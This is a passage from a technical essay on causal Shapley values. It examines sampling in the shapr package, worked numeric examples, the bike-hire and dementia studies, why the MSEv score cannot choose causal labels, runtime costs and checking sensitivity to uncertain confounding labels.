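With seven features, a coalition of one or six features has a weight of 1/7, ten times that of a coalition of three or four. A program can therefore sample coalitions in proportion to their weights, fit the regression to the sample, and stop when the estimated shares are stable enough. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weights, which shapr replaces with a very large number. The shares then add up to the prediction minus the baseline, even if every other $v(S)$ is wrong. The regression works for any value function, so causal values differ from the others only in the rows passed to the model.

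### Drawing the left-out features together

Heskes and colleagues give the sampling procedure as pseudocode in their Algorithm 1, where they comment that the left-out features of a confounded component "can be drawn independently". This is a mistake, because features that no intervention has set stay correlated, and Theorem 1 requires their joint distribution given the component's parents.

For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1x_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A third feature, $X_3$, is independent of both, and the model ignores it. All three features are in one confounded component. We use the average output as the baseline, which equals the correlation, 0.8. We explain the prediction at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which is 1, so there is a difference of 0.2 to divide among the features.

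| Features fixed | $v$ with joint draws | $v$ with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $X_3$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $X_1$ or $X_2$, with or without $X_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$, with or without $X_3$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the value of the set $\{X_3\}$ changes. When $X_3$ is fixed, the average product of the other two is 0.8 with joint draws, but independent draws remove their correlation and lower it to 0. $X_3$ comes first in a third of all orders, so its share becomes −0.8/3, or about −0.27, instead of 0. The shares of $X_1$ and $X_2$ each rise from 0.1 to about 0.23. Both sets of shares add up to 0.2, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

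If the program also computed the baseline from independent draws, the baseline would be 0 instead of 0.8. $X_3$ would then correctly get 0, but the other two features would get 0.5 each, which is five times the correct total.

Independent draws give the same average prediction as joint draws when the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, because the average of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated. The two also agree when a coalition leaves out only one feature of the component, or when the component's parents explain all of the dependence within it. Tree ensembles and neural networks usually contain interactions between features, so a program should draw jointly.

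The shapr source code preserves the dependence between left-out features in the same component. In Olsen's source file *asymmetric and causal Shapley*, the program samples all of a component's left-out features in a single step. When a component has nothing to condition on, the program takes all of the values from the same training row, which preserves the dependence between them, according to a comment in the code. If the user assumes normally distributed features, the code in Jullum and Olsen's *approach gaussian* generates independent random numbers and multiplies them by a factor of the covariance matrix, which restores the correlations.

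The code does contain a different error that affects the option for purely categorical features. When a coalition needs several sampling steps, the function for the first step weights each candidate value by its joint probability with the fixed values, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This gives the conditional distribution given the fixed features, although the probabilities are labeled marginal in the comments. Fixing an effect then changes the distribution of its cause, which an intervention should not do.

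In the toy bike model where 80% of afternoons and 20% of mornings are dry, setting the weather to dry should give an expected forecast of 40. Suppose the data also record whether the saddles are dry, which depends on the weather but doesn't affect the forecast. For the coalition containing only the weather, the program now has two steps, one for the time of day and one for the saddles. According to the code in the August 2025 documentation, it would draw the time of day from dry half-days only and return 52, the conditional value. Without the saddles, a different function handles the single remaining step and returns 40.

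The function addresses a problem with causal sampling, which can combine a fixed value with a cause that never accompanied it in the data, leaving the next step no observations to draw from. Other estimation methods also lack these observations, but they extrapolate. When the temperature is fixed at 13 degrees in the bike study, the program draws the season from the whole year, including July, and then has to generate a humidity value for a 13-degree July day without any such day in the data.

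### The bike and dementia studies

Heskes and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 80% of the days in the bike data and explained its predictions for the rest. Under the marginal rule, temperature received most of the credit for busy summers and quiet winters. The causal rule moved much of this credit to the season, especially the cosine, because fixing the season under this rule also changes the weather.

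The two 13-degree days mentioned earlier show the difference most clearly. The model predicted 6,117 hires for a day in October 2012 at 13 degrees and 6,241 for 3 December at 13.27 degrees. (Both papers date the first day to 10 October, but Olsen's code selects 9 October.) The marginal values for temperature and cosine were much the same on both days, while the causal values differed and attributed the predictions to both the season and the temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season.

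Heskes and colleagues present the causal values as a sensible balance between these extremes, but their comparison of the two days leaves out ordinary conditional values. Olsen added conditional values to the comparison and found them extremely similar to the causal ones. The example is therefore a good argument against marginal values for this question, but it gives no reason to prefer causal values to conditional ones.

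We would expect this similarity from the order and labels. Under both rules, fixing the season changes the weather, and fixing one weather variable changes the others because of the mutual-interaction label. The rules differ mainly when the fixed feature is an effect whose value gives information about its cause, as when a low temperature suggests winter. This difference matters little if the model makes little direct use of the season, as the small marginal values for the cosine suggest. The causal and conditional shares were equal in the chain with $f = 2x_2$ for the same reason.

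Heskes and colleagues assumed that all seven features were jointly normal, which describes the season poorly. Over two full years, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of one half, so about 16% of draws from a normal distribution with that mean and variance fall outside the cosine's range of −1 to 1. Olsen's extension allows more flexible estimators, including one based on decision trees (ctree) and a neural network (vaeac). He considers this flexibility essential because many real datasets are far from normal.

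Olsen also treated temperature and felt temperature, which are highly correlated, as one feature. Separately, each had causal shares between roughly −500 and 500 bikes, while the combined feature's shares ranged from about −1,000 to 1,000. Ranking features by the size of their shares would therefore understate the importance of temperature when it appears in two columns.

In the dementia study, where the causal and marginal values were close, Heskes and colleagues ordered the features using a published causal graph of Alzheimer's disease. They labelled the first group (age, gender, education and the number of copies of a risk gene) and the last group (two biological markers) as confounding.

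Labeling the first group as confounded also simplified the computation. Under confounding, fixing some of the group's features does not affect the others, so the program could sample gender and the gene count directly from the data. It drew the remaining features from normal distributions. Under mutual interaction, it would have needed the distribution of gender given age, education and genes, which a normal distribution cannot provide. This convenience is not evidence for the label, but the features depend on each other so weakly that a wrong label would probably have changed little.

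### Why a fit score cannot choose the label

The package reports a score called MSEv, which may look like a way to test the causal assumptions. For each coalition and each explained case, it takes the squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated coalition value, and then averages:

$$\text{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{N_{\text{coal}}}\sum_S \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

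A lower score means that the coalition values predict the model's output more accurately. Frye and other colleagues proposed it for comparing estimates of *conditional* values, and it suits that purpose because the expected squared error for any coalition splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \hat v)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - v_{\text{cond}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v_{\text{cond}} - \hat v)^2\bigr].$$

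The first part is the same for every method. The second is the distance from the true conditional value, so the score is lowest when $\hat v$ equals that value. A perfect estimate of the causal value therefore scores worse than a perfect estimate of the conditional value when the two differ.

In the toy bike model, the forecast is 60 on 80% of dry half-days and 20 on the rest. The conditional value of dry weather is 52, and its mean squared error is 0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32² = 256. The causal value is 40, which is 20 away from every forecast, so its error is 400. The difference of 144 is the square of the gap between 52 and 40. Choosing the value with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the causal value, which is the right answer to a question about changing the weather.

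For the same reason, the score favours the mutual-interaction label over the confounding label when all features are in one component. The mutual-interaction label gives conditional values and the confounding label gives marginal values, regardless of which label is true.

Olsen's April 2025 results for the bike data cover 144 days. The package stopped early in most runs, so the number of coalitions varies.

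| Rule and estimator | Coalitions used (of 128) | MSEv | Standard error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, normal distribution | 44 | 1,123,200 | 80,740 | 6.6 |
| Conditional, ctree | 46 | 1,087,698 | 70,158 | 33.8 |
| Conditional, XGBoost regression | 48 | 1,150,805 | 66,956 | 7.4 |
| Marginal, normal distribution | 26 | 1,380,661 | 111,239 | 6.4 |
| Causal, normal distribution | 128 | 1,112,304 | 85,462 | 32.7 |
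| Causal, normal copula | 30 | 1,162,757 | 90,975 | 17.0 |

With the normal distribution, the causal run scored slightly better than the conditional one, although conditional values should score better. The gap of about 11,000 is small compared with the standard errors, and the two runs averaged over different coalitions. The choice of coalitions greatly affects the score. The asymmetric conditional runs scored between about 260,000 and 319,000, mainly because they use only coalitions that respect the causal order. Almost all of these coalitions include the trend and most include the season, which makes the prediction easier to guess.

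The marginal rule has the worst score in the table, but this does not make it the wrong rule.

The score can help an analyst choose an estimator once the rule is settled. The analyst can compare ctree with the normal distribution under the conditional rule, using the same coalitions, and then use the better one in the causal sampling steps. But the score only ranks methods. According to Olsen's help page *compute_MSEv_eval_crit* (2025), the size of the score does not show how precise the Shapley values are, although in a simulation study by Olsen and others, methods with lower scores tended to have more accurate conditional shares. Jullum and colleagues add that errors in different coalition values can cancel out in the shares, which the score cannot detect. A good score also does not show that an estimator works for combinations of feature values that causal sampling needs but the data rarely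 contain.

### What the causal rule costs

Heskes and colleagues write that existing code for conditional values extends to causal ones "without additional computational complexity", but in shapr the causal rule is noticeably slower. Olsen's runs with the two temperature features combined give a fairer comparison than the times in the table, because each used all 64 coalitions of the resulting six features. In the table, the causal run with the normal distribution used all 128 coalitions, while the conditional run used 44. In the combined-feature runs, the conditional values took 4.8 seconds, the marginal values 9.2 and the causal values 15.4. The marginal run was slower than the conditional one even though the marginal rule is simpler.

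The causal rule takes longer because most coalitions need several draws in sequence and the program handles each coalition separately, re-estimating a component's distribution even if it has already done so for another coalition. With the original seven features, 95 coalitions require a draw given the trend alone, and most of the distributions for the weather are needed eight times, once for each way of fixing or leaving out the trend, cosine and sine. Saving earlier results would avoid the repeated estimation but could use too much memory.

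This repetition takes little time for the normal distribution, because the formulas are quick to evaluate. Olsen expects a significant delay for ctree, which has to grow new trees. The neural network was the slowest, taking 462 seconds for asymmetric causal values that needed only 20 coalitions, compared with 4.5 seconds for the normal distribution.

When Olsen limited the symmetric causal run to 64 coalitions, the program stopped after 30 and finished in 11 seconds instead of 33. His plots showed only tiny differences in the shares. Using fewer coalitions is reasonable for a first look, but for the comparison in the next step, the sampling error in the shares must be smaller than the effect of the labels.

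### Switching the uncertain labels

No score can determine which label is right, so an analyst who is unsure of one should check whether it changes the attributions. This involves recomputing them with each uncertain label switched, keeping the model, data, case and estimator the same, and reporting the lowest and highest share for each feature. In shapr, switching a label means changing TRUE to FALSE, or the reverse, in the `confounding` argument.

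With $k$ uncertain labels there are $2^k$ combinations, and it is best to run them all. Suppose there are two independent pairs of features, $(X_1, X_2)$ and $(X_3, X_4)$. Each feature is standard normal, and the correlation within each pair is 0.8. The model is $f = x_2x_4$, and the case to be explained has all four features equal to 1.

| Label of first pair | Label of second pair | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
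|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Confounding | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mutual interaction | Confounding | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Confounding | Mutual interaction | 0 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Mutual interaction | Mutual interaction | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

An analyst who started with two confounding labels and switched one at a time would report a range of 0 to 0.13 for $X_1$, but the full range is 0 to 0.19. The model multiplies $x_2$ by $x_4$, so the credit that $X_1$ gets for changing $X_2$ also depends on how $X_4$ responds. In every row, $X_2$ has a larger share than $X_1$, and $X_4$ has a larger share than $X_3$. Those conclusions are safe, but whether $X_2$ matters more than $X_4$ depends on the labels.

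In the bike study, two components have more than one feature, so there are four combinations of labels. At 33 seconds for each run with all 128 coalitions, the check would take a little over two minutes. The check would be worth doing because the weather label was a guess. Treating the season as a single feature would remove its label and leave two runs.

Random sampling also changes the shares, so the analyst should rerun one combination with a different random seed. If the label changes a share no more than the seed does, the analyst needs more samples before concluding anything about that label.

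The causal order can be as uncertain as the labels. For the earlier model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, switching the label of a single component changes the share of $X_1$ only from 2 to 2.25. If an arrow in either direction is also allowed, the share ranges from 1.25 to 3. When the direction is uncertain, the runs should therefore include each plausible order.

The true share can fall outside even the wider range, because the range covers only explanations that Theorem 1 can represent. In the earlier drug example, every order and label gives the dose a share of 0, although its causal share is 0.5. A narrow range is reassuring only if the analyst has other grounds for ruling out selection before the intervention, feedback that does not follow the equilibrium process, and a hidden cause combined with a direct influence.

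### When the whole graph is known

Labels become unnecessary if the analyst knows every arrow and every hidden common cause. The remaining problem is then the number of coalitions, which doubles with each feature. The graph can reduce it, since coalitions often share a value. In the chain $A \to B \to C$, where the model uses only $C$, the last fixed feature in the chain determines the value, and fixing anything before it makes no difference. Eight coalitions have only four distinct values, which we can call $v_0$ (nothing fixed), $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_C$. Counting the orders in which each change occurs gives the exact shares:

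$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_A &= \tfrac{1}{3}(v_A - v_0),\\
\phi_B &= \tfrac{1}{3}(v_B - v_0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(v_B - v_A),\\
\phi_C &= \tfrac{1}{3}(v_C - v_0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(v_C - v_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_C - v_B).
\end{aligned}$$

If the four values are 0, 2, 4 and 6, the shares are 0.67, 1.67 and 3.67. A chain of 20 features has 21 distinct values instead of more than a million. Parafita and colleagues already used such repetitions to save time when sampling coalitions. Witter and colleagues (2026) compute do-Shapley values exactly, meaning without error from sampling coalitions, in time proportional to the number of distinct groups of coalitions. Each distinct value still has to come from data or a fitted causal model, and an error in the graph carries over into the result. Neither method saves time when the model uses every feature directly.

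DAG-SHAP (2026), another method for fully known graphs, intervenes on individual arrows instead of whole features. Intervening on an arrow changes the value that one effect receives from its cause, while the cause's other effects still receive the old value. This addresses the objection that a single indirect effect does not show which route an influence took.

Suppose a salary model adds twice a person's seniority to the quality of their employer, and each unit of education raises seniority by 0.5 and employer quality by 1. For someone whose education is 2 units above average, changing only the arrow to seniority raises the expected prediction by 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, and changing only the arrow to employer quality raises it by 1 × 2 = 2. An auditor can see each amount separately, whereas the formula by Heskes and colleagues would give a combined indirect effect of 4 if education is the first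 feature fixed. In a model with interactions, the amount for an arrow would depend on which other arrows had already changed, so the calculation would again have to average over orders.

A partial order is enough to place education before seniority and employer, but separating the routes also requires knowing whether seniority affects where people work. If it does, part of the effect that reaches the prediction through the employer passes through seniority first, and the auditor has to decide whether that part is fair.
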